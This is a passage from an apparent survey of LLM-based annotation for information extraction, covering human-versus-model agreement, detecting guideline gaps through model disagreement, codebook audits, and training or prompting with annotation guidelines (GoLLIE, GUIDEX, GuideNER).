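A comparable test for spans would give several people and several models the same written guidelines and complete documents. The people would work alone, and the researchers would keep each person's annotations separate instead of merging them into one set of reference labels. They could then calculate F1 for every pair of annotators and compare the scores of human pairs with those of human-model pairs.

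They would also need to break the results down by type of case, such as pronouns, repeated mentions or general disease terms, and record the direction of each difference. If models diverge systematically, their answers will differ in the same direction on a type of case that people handle consistently, whereas if the difficulty is shared, people will be divided on those cases too. Adding a trained team as a third group would show how much of the human advantage comes from conventions missing from the written instructions.

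Comparing models with people requires several people, because individuals have their own habits. In the Italian auction study, some annotators wrote "lotto unico" (single lot) whenever a notice offered only one lot, even if the notice called it "lotto 2". Others copied the name from the notice. Mistakes in the lot field accounted for two-thirds of the properties that annotators listed but were missing from the reference. Alva Principe and colleagues trained the annotators with a short demonstration and no written instructions, so the study doesn't show how people read guidelines. But someone who compared a model with just one of these annotators could have mistaken a personal habit for the way people generally interpret the task.

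Universal NER v2 comes closest to such a test for entities, since the models received the annotators' own guidelines unadjusted. Its results suggest that models do diverge systematically, because they scored 0.497 against human agreement of 0.741 and overlooked the rule on geopolitical entities. But the comparison isn't quite even. Blevins and colleagues scored each model against the one person who had annotated the most documents in a dataset, but measured human agreement only on documents that annotators had in common, sometimes little more than 5% of the total. The volunteers also coordinated through a shared Discord server, where they could presumably discuss hard cases. The models labelled one sentence at a time, so they may have lacked the context to tell whether the White House is a building or an administration. Blevins and colleagues also chose the models partly for their low cost,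 so stronger ones might narrow the gap.

Universal NER v2 doesn't cover relations, and testing them would require an additional control. If one annotator marks "Trent Lott" and another marks "Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott", strict scoring treats their Membership relations as different even though both linked him to the same party. Researchers would therefore have to run the test twice, once with the entities supplied and once without, to find out whether people and models disagree about the relation or only about which words to include in the entity.

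## How can one find a gap and tell it from a model error?

Few projects can pay for a panel of trained annotators before they start. Most begin with instructions, a lot of unlabelled text and perhaps a few reference labels. They can still detect some gaps by running the model more than once on the same text. If the instructions leave a case open and the model has no settled way of handling it, its answer will sometimes change between runs.

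### Asking the same question again

Pang and colleagues turned this into a confidence score. They had gpt-3.5-turbo answer each question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. If p(c|x) is the share of answers that put input x in class c, the score is

confid(x) = Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x)

For the company notices they took eight answers to each question and asked a separate yes-or-no question for each of four types of event. For share reductions, the question was whether a shareholder had sold off a particular number of shares. Suppose the model answers yes all eight times for Huang Shengqiu's 168,700 shares. Then p is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the score is 0, the highest possible. Now suppose that for the 100 shares Peng Xunde still holds, the model answers no five times and yes three times. With natural logarithms, the score is

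0.625 × ln 0.625 + 0.375 × ln 0.375 = −0.29 − 0.37 = −0.66

An even split would score −0.69, so a 5–3 split is close to the lowest confidence that two classes allow.

Eight answers make a small sample. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time has a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of giving it all eight times, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the model always gives the same answer.

Pang and colleagues used the score to decide which cases people should label, so that a model could write rules from them. Picking the cases with the lowest confidence instead of random ones raised the final F1 by 0.1 to 2.3 points on four types of event and by 1.1 points on relations. The benefit is small, but the test is indirect because it measures the quality of the final rules. For relations, the method kept 500 cases from a pool of 1,000, which left little room for selection.

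In their study of yes-or-no classification, Nakamura and colleagues also found that running one model repeatedly can help identify ambiguous texts, though this worked better with some models than others. Making small changes to the prompt helped in a similar way, since most models were more likely to change their answers on texts that people had disagreed about.

Agreement between outputs is harder to count in extraction, because two complete records are rarely identical. Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Do not be greedy, THINK TWICE*, had models fill in event templates for whole news articles, 64 times per article. Choosing the most common output often failed because that output was empty. They therefore measured partial agreement by computing each output's F1 score against every other output, treating the other as the reference, and chose the output with the highest total.

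Choosing the output that agreed most with the others worked better than generating a single answer, but that output was often not the most accurate. On BETTER, a dataset of long articles about protests, epidemics and other events, Qwen3-32B scored 16.1 with one answer generated without randomness and 19.5 with the output that agreed most with the others. This was still far below the 36.7 that the best of the 64 outputs would have scored. The comparison with the best output is somewhat unfair, because finding it requires the reference labels and its high score is partly due to luck.

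Zubillaga and colleagues wanted a better answer rather than a list of doubtful cases. To find gaps, it would be more useful to count how many runs marked each span. If GPT-5 marked "short stature" as a disease in four runs out of eight, that phrase would be worth checking even if the rest of the record was marked the same way every time.

### Asking several models

A second source of variation is the difference between models. The Gini impurity that Nakamura and colleagues used for their 13 models works here too. If nine models answer yes and four answer no, then

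2p(1 − p) = 2 × 9/13 × 4/13 = 0.43

which is close to the maximum of 0.5. Such splits are more common on the texts that divide people, as the previous section described. The signal also held up with people who had no part in the project. When 165 crowd workers coded the ten most disputed and the ten least disputed texts from each study, their own impurity was 14 percentage points higher on the disputed ones.

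Nakamura and colleagues recommend first coding a small random sample by hand, then having reviewers examine the texts on which models disagree. They also advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because a weak model may disagree with the others for reasons unrelated to the instructions.

With more than two labels, entropy is the usual measure. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, divided it by its maximum for n models, so that the result runs from 0 to 1:

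D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here p_c is the share of models that chose label c. With six models, D is 0.39 for a 3–3 split, 0.61 for a 2–2–2 split, and 1 for six different answers. Sorting by D can therefore rank a missing rule too low, because an even split between two labels is what one would expect from a missing tie-break, yet it scores below more scattered answers. The sentence about the shipments in the stock, for example, has two plausible labels, so the models could at most split evenly between them, which would give a D of 0.39.

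He, Zhou and colleagues tested the measure on a classification task with 30 labels for what mathematics tutors do in a session, such as giving a hint. Six models from six companies labelled 6,595 utterances that no expert had coded. The researchers ranked the labels by how much the models disagreed on them, then compared the models' labels with experts' labels on other sessions. Weighted F1 was 0.295 for the ten most disputed labels and 0.660 for the ten least disputed, so disagreement was a good predictor of where the models would make errors.

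Models from different companies also disagreed with one another much more than models from the same company did. The researchers had first prompted models to imitate individual experts, using the experts' writing and dissertations, but this produced little variation.

Disagreement shows that a case is difficult, but not why. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) separates two causes of disagreement in a task where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sometimes the sentences have more than one reading, and sometimes they are clear but the instructions don't cover them, for instance when the second sentence is a question. A new rule can settle every case where the second sentence is a question. For ambiguous sentences, a rule can specify which reading to record, but it can't establish what the sentence means.

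Repeating the question with several models gives further evidence of whether the problem is in the instructions or in a model. If one model answers Content-Container eight times out of eight and another answers Entity-Destination eight times out of eight, each is interpreting the task consistently, and it makes sense to check the instructions for a missing rule. If one model splits 5–3 while all the others agree, the problem is more likely to be in that model.

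### Errors that raise no alarm

All of these measures detect variation, so they miss any error that a model makes every time. A model that always leaves out pronouns will leave out "She" in all eight runs and get a perfect confidence score. Adding models helps only if they don't all make the same error. In the study of translations into Egyptian Arabic, four models from different developers all failed to apply the same plain rule.

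In extraction, a shared omission is especially easy to miss, because a phrase that no run of any model marks never appears on a list of disputed spans.

Tai and Li provide data on how often models share errors. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B both labelled news reports from BFRS, the dataset of political violence in Pakistan. Llama put nine assassinations under Other and 15 cases of Other under Assassination. Gemma also mislabelled eight of the nine and nine of the 15, apparently in the same way. Comparing the two models' labels would therefore have missed 17 of Llama's 24 errors between these categories. Meta and Google developed the models separately, so a common developer can't explain the shared errors. As described below, Tai and Li traced much of the confusion to the codebook, and a misleading instruction can lead several models to the same wrong answer.

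### Asking a model to list the ambiguities

A model can also read the instructions and list what they leave open. He, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the codebook entry for a label, the entries it competed with, and disputed utterances with the models' reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol described the recurring ambiguities and turned them into six questions per label. The questions covered the core of the label, what must be present, what to exclude, how to distinguish the label from its nearest neighbor, how to treat mixed cases, and one edge case. Two experts answered questions on 12 labels, and the model used their answers to revise the codebook.

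The study compared this with other ways of revising the same early codebook. The table shows how often the six models' combined answers matched the experts' labels on 4,032 utterances after each revision.

| Who revised the codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 53.4% |
| A model alone | 53.1% |
| A model, with experts correcting its edits (best version) | 53.7% |
| A model, from experts' answers to its questions (best version) | 60.5% |
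| A model, from experts' labels and reasons for 120 disputed cases | 64.9% |
| The two experts, over six months | 57.8% |

The model working alone had the same disputed cases and could identify the unclear boundaries, but only the experts could say which side of each boundary they wanted. Having them correct the model's edits hardly helped, perhaps because people tend to approve a plausible sentence, whereas an open question gives them nothing to approve.

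The questions seem to have found real gaps. Both experts had spent six months on the codebook, yet they rated the questions 7 out of 7 for raising important distinctions they hadn't considered. Answering took each expert about three hours, but the method is slower than that suggests, because their answers drew on everything they had learned while labelling, including from the test utterances. Someone in the first week of a project would probably answer less well.

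In *SAGE*, Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) used models on real annotation guidelines from clients of their company, Centific. Their system split 115 documents into 3,896 rules and listed 1,040 gaps, about nine per document, each with a question for a manager to answer. It also found 113 contradictions. They checked the model that graded the rules by comparing its grades with experts' labels on 300 rules. They have no such check for the gaps, so it is unknown how many of the 1,040 were genuine or how many others the system missed. The count alone is weak evidence, because a model asked for ambiguities can nearly always produce another one.

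Work on network protocols suggests a more systematic way to search for gaps. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) concerns messages that a protocol's formal syntax permits but whose handling its written procedures don't specify. In information extraction, the schema can serve as the syntax. The table for share sales, for example, allows a start date with no end date, an average price with no number of shares, and two rows for the same shareholder. A model could go through such combinations and check whether the guidelines determine what to enter for each. This would find gaps in the format more easily than gaps in the definition of a concept such as "disease".

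No one seems to have tested how many gaps in extraction guidelines these lists miss, but such a test would be easy to build. One could delete a known rule, such as SemEval's rule on motion verbs, and check whether the model produces the question that the rule answered. The model might have memorized public guidelines during training, so unpublished ones would be better.

### Auditing a codebook

When reference labels exist, a researcher can also find the errors on which every model agrees. Deciding what caused them is harder. Tai and Li propose a five-step audit and apply it to two published classification codebooks. For the political-violence codebook, they had Llama label a development set of 573 reports for diagnosis and set aside another 1,045 for the final test.

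The first step is to screen the classes one at a time. An overall score can hide a serious problem in a small class. On these 573 reports, a version of Mistral-7B that Halterman and Keith had fine-tuned scored a weighted F1 of 0.784, well above Llama's 0.714, but only 0.232 on Other. Tai and Li look for a class whose F1 is clearly below all the rest, and for the class with the largest difference between precision and recall:

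A = precision − recall

A large positive A, where precision is well above recall, means that the model uses the label too rarely. A large negative A means that it uses the label too freely. To guard against chance, the documents are resampled thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting A values must exclude zero. The class "Other" had the lowest F1, at 0.404, followed by government attacks on civilians, at 0.597. The latter also had the largest difference between precision (0.85) and recall (0.46). Both classes went on to review.

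The next step is to build a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gave each label to documents from each class. Of the 50 reports with the reference label Other, Llama got 21 right and put 15 under Assassination. It also put 13 riots under Other. It confused government attacks on civilians most often with government attacks on armed groups.

In the third step, a person reads five documents from each error pattern alongside the codebook entries, or up to ten if the cause remains unclear. They then assign each case to one of four causes.

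| What the reviewer finds | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the reference label | Model error | Improve the prompt or the model |
| The rule clearly supports the model's label, or similar documents have different reference labels | Reference-label issue | Re-examine the labels |
| The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and the existing definition is enough to repair it | Codebook defect | Rewrite the entry |
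| An answer would need a criterion that the definition doesn't contain | Substantive issue | Have a domain expert decide |

Codebook defects and substantive issues both arise from incomplete instructions. "Model error" covers both cases where the model read an instruction differently and cases where it failed to follow a rule. To tell these two apart, a reviewer would need to check whether the model applies the same rule correctly to other documents.

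An error can also be wrongly blamed on the model if the model never received the relevant rule. The political-violence codebook is long, so Tai and Li's program selected up to nine entries for each report and could have left out the right one. The program included the right entry for 96.9% of the reports, so omissions explain few of the errors.

Researchers revise the codebook only to fix codebook defects, and only if the same faulty clause turns up in most of the cases reviewed. This keeps them from rewriting a definition just to raise a score. Finally, they run the original and revised codebooks on the reports set aside at the start.

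### Were the labels really inconsistent?

Tai and Li did not change the entry for government attacks on civilians, because they concluded that the reference labels were at fault. They give six reports of security forces destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants. The reference labels classify three as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on armed groups. Llama labeled all six as attacks on armed groups.

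But the six labels follow a pattern. In the three reports labeled civilian, police or troops demolished the buildings, apparently on the ground, while in the three labeled as armed groups, helicopters or jets attacked from the air. A seventh report, which Halterman and Keith had flagged as doubtful, also fits. In it, forces with tanks and artillery destroyed eight houses during a search, and the label is civilian.

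The original coders may have treated an air strike as an act of combat and a demolition as an act against property. If so, the labels are consistent and the codebook lacks a rule, which calls for a different remedy. Seven examples are too few to establish such a convention, because people can often find some pattern in a set that small. Sorting the rest of the class by method of attack would be a quick way to check.

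*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* reports that the model skipped disease mentions that also name a gene, such as "adenomatous polyposis coli", which the NCBI Disease annotators had marked. The study suggests that experts annotating the corpus today would probably tag such a term as a gene, because current systems can look for genes and diseases at the same time. Skipping these mentions is a model error under the old labels, but experts on a new project that extracts both types would need to decide whether it is an error there.

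A confusion matrix for extraction would also need a row and a column for "nothing marked". Many errors would fall there, and the reviewer would have to read the surrounding text to see what the model skipped.

### Unexplained bodies

The errors in choosing between Other and Assassination had a clearer source. The entry for Other mostly listed exclusions, and a clarification extended Assassination to any body found with bullet wounds, so an unexplained body by a road could go under either label.

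Tai and Li first replaced all the class names with codes to check whether the name "Other" was the problem. F1 for Other fell from 0.404 to 0.235, so the name was helping, and they kept it.

They then rewrote the entry for Other so that the label applies only when the report contains too little information about the perpetrator and the target to support any other class, or when the event lies outside all of them, as when unexploded ordnance injures someone. They also instructed coders not to use Other as a default. In a second revision, they narrowed the clarification under Assassination. A body with bullet wounds now counts only if the report shows that someone singled out the victim, for example by attacking a named person at home. Otherwise the report goes under Other.

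The table gives Llama's F1 on the 1,045 reports that played no part in the diagnosis.

| Class | Original codebook | Other rewritten | Both rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Average of all 12 classes | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The total gain for Other was 0.106, with a 95% interval from 0.031 to 0.185. Riot improved too, although its own entry stayed the same. Much of Riot's improvement probably came from a note in the new text for Other that a clash between groups is a riot even if it isn't political. The gain for Assassination could be chance.

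The average hardly moved because other classes got worse. Recall for government attacks on civilians, for example, fell from 0.33 to 0.26. A researcher who studies unexplained killings would welcome the revision, but one who studies state violence might prefer the original.

Gemma's F1 rose by 0.052 for Other and 0.080 for Riot with the same two revisions, which suggests that the defect was in the codebook and not just in how Llama read it.

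One could object that Tai and Li changed the concept. The original clarification applied Assassination to bodies with marks of violence or torture, perhaps deliberately, on the view that such a body is itself evidence of a targeted killing. Tai and Li reply, in effect, that the definition already required deliberate targeting, so the clarification contradicted it. The held-out labels partly support them. Under the revised codebook, Llama correctly identified 53 of the 100 reports that the original coders had labelled Other, up from 42, so the new wording seems closer to how the coders labelled reports.

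### A rule that helped one model and hurt another

Tai and Li's other case is the codebook for statements about European Council summits. Llama overused the leftover class, Descriptive. It gave that label to 70 of the 172 statements in the development set, 29 of them wrongly. The cause was the codebook's conflicting guidance on what Europe "must" or "should" do. Tai and Li added a rule that such a statement is Descriptive only when it credits no specific actor. On 321 held-out statements, Llama's F1 for Credit-sharing rose from 0.589 to 0.653, and its average over the four classes rose from 0.651 to 0.679. Its F1 for Descriptive fell slightly, and Gemma's held-out average didn't improve.

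When Tai and Li repeated the diagnosis with Gemma, they found a problem with a different class, Credit-sharing. Gemma missed many cases of it, often because it treated jointly claimed credit as the speaker's own. For example, a prime minister might announce that her government fought for a deal and that all the member states delivered it together. The codebook had a rule for crediting one's own government and a rule for crediting the EU, but none for crediting both with the same result. Tai and Li added a rule that joint credit is Credit-sharing even if the speaker emphasises her own part, and tested it with both models.

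| Change in F1 after adding the joint-credit rule | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-sharing, held-out set | −0.029 | +0.044 |
| Average of four classes, held-out set | −0.035 | +0.018 |
| Credit-sharing, development set | +0.014 | +0.001 |
| Average of four classes, development set | +0.024 | −0.030 |

On the held-out set, the rule helped Gemma but hurt Llama, which began to report shared credit where there was none. This cancelled all of Llama's gain from the earlier revision. Tai and Li conclude that a revision should be tested on the model that will do the extraction.

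That advice is sensible, but the evidence for this contrast is weak. On the development set, the averages moved in the opposite directions, and the rule hardly improved Gemma's Credit-sharing score, even though errors on those statements had prompted the rule. The held-out set deserves more weight because it is larger and its main changes are less likely to be due to chance. Still, with samples of this size, a few statements can decide whether a rule appears to help.

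The joint-credit rule also shows that a codebook defect can be hard to distinguish from a substantive issue. The existing definitions don't say whether a boast that mentions one's partners counts as sharing credit, and answering that is arguably a decision about the concept. The two models had filled this gap differently, and they also interpreted the added rule differently.

### How much five documents can establish

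The computed parts of the audit look fairly stable. When Tai and Li repeatedly cut the development sets to 20 documents per class, Other still had the lowest F1 in 96% of the draws, the confusion with Assassination reappeared in 97%, and Descriptive stood out in all of them. These draws all came from the same development sets, so results from a new sample might vary more.

Attributing errors to a particular clause rests on much less evidence. Suppose a faulty clause causes only 30% of the errors in some pattern. If a reviewer reads five of those errors at random, there is about a 16% chance that three or more come from that clause, and the reviewer would then rewrite an entry that wasn't the main problem. If the clause causes 70% of the errors, the reviewer has the same 16% chance of missing it. Reading ten errors instead of five reduces the risk of a false alarm to about 5%. These figures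 are only a guide, because Tai and Li choose their documents deliberately rather than at random. The figures also assume that the reviewer judges every document correctly, and the reports about militants' hideouts give some reason to doubt that.

A held-out test can catch some of these mistakes if it is large enough. Tai and Li give a rule of thumb for the easiest case, where a revision corrects d of the n documents in a class and introduces no new errors. The improvement is d/n and its standard error is about √d/n, so their ratio is √d. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, the ratio must reach 2.8, so d must be about 8. If the error affects 8% of a class, the test set therefore needs about 100 documents from that class. An edge case that affects one document in a thousand would need 8,000, so researchers would have to search for examples of rare cases.

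Even a large and lasting rise in F1 shows only that the model now reproduces the reference labels better, as Tai and Li acknowledge, not that the new wording is right. If the original coders shared a bad habit, the revision that leads the model to reproduce it most closely will score highest. Tai and Li suggest a stronger test, in which people outside the project apply the old and new versions independently. If they agreed with each other more often when using the new entry for Assassination, that would be good evidence that it is clearer. The researchers who use the data would still have to decide whether a body by the road should count as an assassination.

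## Does supplying or training on full guidelines help?

Full guidelines can be put in the prompt of a general-purpose model or used in training. In the second approach, a model is fine-tuned on many extraction tasks, each with its own guidelines, so that it learns to use the guidelines that come with a new task.

### Guidelines as code

The second approach began in 2023 with GoLLIE. Sainz and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Code-LLaMA, an open model for program code, on 12 datasets of mostly news and biomedical text. A GoLLIE prompt looks like a Python file. Each label is a class, with its definition in a note under the class name and a few typical instances in a comment. For example, the note for the class Metric defines it as a measure of how well AI systems perform, and the comment lists instances such as "mean squared error". The text to analyse comes next, and the model completes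 the file with a list of the instances it finds. For a sentence about measuring accuracy by error rate, it lists "accuracy" and "error rate" as separate Metrics.

As with the models that Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned, training can teach a model the usual labels without teaching it to use the definitions. Sainz and colleagues therefore disturbed the training data in five ways:

- They shuffled the order of the classes.
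- They deleted some classes at random, along with the matching answers, so that the model would extract only what the prompt defined.
- They paraphrased the definitions.
- They varied the typical instances, drawing five at a time from a pool of ten.
- They replaced label names with placeholders such as LABEL_1.

GoLLIE was compared with the same base model trained on the same data without guidelines. On the datasets used in training, guidelines made almost no difference, with an average F1 of 73.0 with them and 73.3 without. The labelled sentences had already taught both models the conventions. On datasets that neither model had trained on, the average rose from 42.3 without guidelines to 55.3 with them, and a larger GoLLIE with 34 billion parameters reached 57.2.

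Sainz and colleagues then removed one training measure at a time.

| Version of GoLLIE (7 billion parameters) | Average F1 on new datasets |
|---|---|
| Complete | 55.3 |
| No shuffling | 55.9 |
| No paraphrases | 54.8 |
| No placeholder names | 54.6 |
| No deleted classes | 54.0 |
| No typical instances | 49.9 |
| No guidelines and none of these measures | 42.3 |

Using placeholder names did not make a statistically significant difference, though they seem like the most direct remedy for label priors. Sainz and colleagues point out that training already limited how far the model could memorise the guidelines, because it scored only the model's answers.

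The typical instances, which are short lists of examples, mattered much more. Removing them lowered GoLLIE's score by 5.4 points, about two-fifths of its 13-point advantage over the model without guidelines. The definitions probably account for most of the rest, although no version removed the definitions alone.

### Which labels improved?

GoLLIE's gains varied greatly from label to label. With guidelines, F1 rose from 13.6 to 69.1 for Media and from 2.7 to 63.9 for Task. Both names are vague, but the guidelines define Media as covering titles of films, books and songs as well as fictional characters and languages, and Task as a research problem in AI. On E3C, a biomedical dataset whose labels largely overlap with those used in training, F1 fell slightly with guidelines, from 59.8 to 59.0.

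Some of GoLLIE's low scores came from annotations that didn't follow the guidelines. In one dataset, the guidelines for the Time label include years, and GoLLIE marked them, but the annotators had not. Its F1 for Time was 3.5.

In other cases, GoLLIE did not follow the guidelines. One dataset of scientific text has a label for scientists and reserves Person for everyone else, but GoLLIE still labelled scientists as Person, and its F1 for Scientist was only 5.8. The same kind of rule worked for writers, though, with F1 rising from 4.2 to 65.1.

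GoLLIE also tended to label political parties as organisations, as most of its news datasets do. Fine-tuning had thus strengthened this tendency while teaching the model to use definitions. Sainz and colleagues expected more varied training data to fix this.

### More guidelines, or a better base model?

People have written guidelines for only a limited number of datasets, so De La Fuente, Sainz and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDEX*, had a model write new ones. Llama 3.1 70B summarised each of about 10,000 educational web pages, arranged the main facts in a structured record, wrote a definition for each kind of information, and extracted the instances. A program then ran the resulting code and discarded entries that did not match their own schema. The final dataset has 28,677 labels, including Symptom and MOOCDesign.

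De La Fuente and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on this dataset, on the human-labelled datasets behind GoLLIE, or on both, and tested it on seven datasets not used in training.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30.1 |
| Synthetic data only | 37.1 |
| Human-labelled data only | 62.8 |
| Synthetic data, then human-labelled data | 64.2 |

GoLLIE averaged 58.0 on the same seven datasets, 6.2 points below the final model. The model was already 4.8 points ahead before the synthetic data was added, probably mainly because of its newer base model. The synthetic data added the other 1.4 points, which is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

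The newer base model also seems to have reduced GoLLIE's trouble with fine distinctions. Trained only on the human-labelled data, it scored 38.4 on Scientist and 58.6 on PoliticalParty, compared with GoLLIE's 5.8 and 34.9. Both models were trained on the same datasets, so a lack of varied training data can't have been the whole problem. Adding the synthetic data raised the scores to 51.2 and 65.3.

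Some of those last gains may come from the model's greater familiarity with the label names rather than better use of guidelines. More than 90% of the label names in the group of datasets that includes the science and politics texts also appear in the synthetic data. Training the model on the same synthetic data without definitions would separate the two explanations.

Other systems did well without guidelines. GLiNER-L, a small model with 0.3 billion parameters that receives only the label names, averaged 60.9 in the comparison by De La Fuente and colleagues, ahead of GoLLIE. *Beyond Boundaries* (2024) trains a model on many datasets after reorganising their labels into one shared taxonomy. On Chinese texts, this model scored 57.9 without guidelines, while a baseline with expert-written guidelines scored 56.5. Adding guidelines or a few examples improved the taxonomy-trained model further.

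### Telling Transport from Extradite

Most studies of training with guidelines focus on entities. Srivastava, Pati and Yao fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to extract events, using ACE05 and RichERE, two datasets with detailed event types. The human-written ACE guidelines did not improve performance, but some machine-written guidelines that contrasted similar event types did.

In their example, a contrastive guideline distinguishes Extradite from Transport by legal enforcement, which the ACE guidelines leave out. Separate definitions of the two event types can both fit the invented sentence "Spain sent the suspect to Miami to stand trial," but this distinction makes "sent" an Extradite event.

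A contrast can also misplace the boundary between event types. If legal force were the only test for Extradite, taking a defendant across town to court in a prison van would count as an extradition. The contrast has to supplement the definition of Extradite, which still needs to exclude such transfers.

The official guidelines didn't help, which resembles GoLLIE's result on its own training datasets. A contrast is more useful where the labelled sentences give little evidence about a boundary. That would fit the study's findings that guidelines improved results on rare event types and helped models transfer from one dataset's event types to another's. However, the benefit depended on having a reasonable amount of labelled data.

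Prompts can also explain how similar entity types differ. *EvoPrompt* (Tong, Ding and Wei) has a model summarise each type's definition and the distinctions between similar types, then repeatedly revise both. This requires no fine-tuning.

### Pasting in the original guidelines

Sainz and colleagues turned to training partly because prompting seemed to fail. They cite results in which gpt-3.5-turbo, with definitions in its prompt, scored around 20 on two collections of texts, one about music and one about politics. But De La Fuente and colleagues, citing a different study, list ChatGPT at 66.6 and 68.5 on the same collections. The prompts and perhaps the scoring differed, so the low scores are weak evidence that a general-purpose model can't use guidelines.

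*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* found that giving GPT-4o the full human guidelines raised its strict F1 on NCBI Disease from 0.36 to 0.46. Precision rose from 0.38 to 0.57 and recall only from 0.35 to 0.39, so the guidelines reduced wrong answers more than missed ones. F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.42 for phrases that name several diseases at once, but fell slightly for general disease classes, from 0.22 to 0.20. GPT-5 later gained more from the same guidelines, as described earlier. Kim and colleagues found that models from all three families they tested used guidelines better when they reasoned more.

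### Written for people with training

Human annotators usually receive guidance beyond the text itself. For *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, Fonseca and Cohen (2023) hired three people to classify sentences from company reports by the kind of "capital" discussed, such as financial, human or natural. Each annotator received individual training and guidelines with examples. After the first report, Fonseca and Cohen improved the guidelines and discussed common misunderstandings with each annotator.

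They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Between the first and second reports, agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.45 for one pair of annotators and from 0.35 to 0.60 for another, but stayed at 0.35 for the third. The improvement reflects both the new text and the conversations, but a model would receive only the text.

Guidelines can also depend on how human annotators work. These guidelines give a sentence about lost software-licence revenue that reduced margins by $5 million as an example of intellectual capital, though a reader could just as well call it financial. The annotators could record a second kind of capital for such a sentence, but the models had to name one category.

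Fonseca and Cohen considered the human guidelines too uneven for their main tests, partly because the guidelines refer to outside material, and used definitions drafted by GPT-3.5 instead. When given the human definitions, the models tended to rely on prior knowledge of the concepts instead, most clearly when definitions were attached to the wrong labels. With the correct labels, however, the human definitions raised GPT-4's average agreement with the annotators (unweighted kappa) from 0.45 to 0.50. Uneven guidelines may therefore still contain useful conventions that are lost in a tidier rewrite.

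References to outside material cause trouble in extraction too. The NCBI Disease annotators used two medical databases, MeSH and OMIM, to decide what counts as a disease. MeSH avoids giving two concepts the same abbreviation. Myotonic dystrophy was "DM" in the earlier example because "MD" already stood for muscular dystrophy. Ambiguous abbreviations made up about half of the problem terms in the error analysis. Someone who knows the database can resolve them, but a model given only the guidelines has to guess.

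Missing information doesn't explain every omission. GPT-4o often skipped "tumor", one of the most common mentions in the corpus. There is a medical argument for not calling a tumor a disease, since it is a physical mass, but the guidelines make an explicit exception for the word. The model seems to have kept its own idea of a disease despite this instruction.

### Rules or examples?

In *GuideNER*, Huang, Xu and colleagues argue that guidelines work better than examples for extracting entities. They had a model write short rules from the labelled training sentences instead of using the original guidelines, which run to more than 70 pages for ACE entities.

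The model first names a pattern for each labelled entity. For Karachi, labelled as a location, the pattern might be "city". The model then labels the sentence again using the patterns, and the system keeps only the patterns that lead to the right answer. Finally, the system counts how often each pattern succeeds and puts the most successful ones for each entity type into a fixed prompt. The table gives F1 for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GENIA is a dataset of molecular biology texts.

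| Prompt | CoNLL03 | ACE05 | GENIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples | 72.4 | 51.3 | 46.3 |
| Examples similar to each new sentence (GPT-NER) | 85.9 | 60.0 | 52.1 |
| GuideNER's rules | 90.3 | 68.6 | 64.8 |

The rules did best on all three datasets, with a prompt less than a sixth as long as GPT-NER's. But they drew on the labels of a whole training set, and the prompt still included some examples. The results therefore show that rules can be a compact way to use labelled data, but not that someone without labelled data should write guidelines rather than label examples.

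GuideNER's rules also differ from human guidelines in ways that matter for edge cases. The system keeps the most common patterns, whereas much of a human guideline document covers uncommon ones. If two entity types share a pattern, the system assigns it only to the type where it is more frequent, so the rules don't explain the overlap.

The check can discard a correct rule. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, the training data labels the Mohajir National Movement as an organisation, and the model proposes the pattern "movement". The model then fails to mark the name when applying the pattern, so the system drops that rule. The final rules therefore leave out conventions the model has trouble applying, which are often the ones an author most needs to explain.

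Adding more rules helped only up to a point. On ACE05, F1 rose from 60.7 with five rules per entity type to 68.6 with 20, then slipped to 67.8 with 30. Choosing the five rules most similar to each sentence scored only 46.7, below the prompt with a few examples. A sentence about Karachi may share no words with a rule that cities are locations, so a search for similar text can miss the rule.

Earlier work found that giving examples random labels barely affects a model's performance, which was part of the case against examples. In swapped-label tests by Mishra and colleagues, however, models often followed the changed labels, which suggests that the labels do matter.

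Using more examples can also work very well. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, put hundreds of examples in the prompt and matched or beat BERT, a smaller model, trained on the full labelled datasets. Bai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Guided In-Context Learning for Named Entity Recognition*, used training labels to identify informative words, chose examples based on those words, and had the model reconsider error-prone words. Their results came close to those of fine-tuning. Both methods need labelled text, which a new project may not have.

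### When do definitions matter most?

Goyal and colleagues compared prompts with label names alone, with definitions added, and with both definitions and three worked examples added. The averages below cover all eight models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Dataset | Names only | With definitions | With definitions and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER-139 (types of financial figure) | 3.3 | 38.6 | 35.6 |
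| EBM-NLP (details of clinical trials) | 20.2 | 27.1 | 31.7 |
| Nemotron-PII (personal information) | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Synth PII Fin (personal information in financial documents) | 36.6 | 33.9 | 33.2 |

Definitions helped most with specialised labels. FiNER-139 has 139 types of financial figure, and without definitions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 got none right. With definitions, Opus 4.6's score rose from 8.8 to 57.5. Adding examples improved results further on the clinical trials, perhaps because examples show where a span should end. They brought no further improvement on the financial figures, where three examples can cover only a few of the 139 types.

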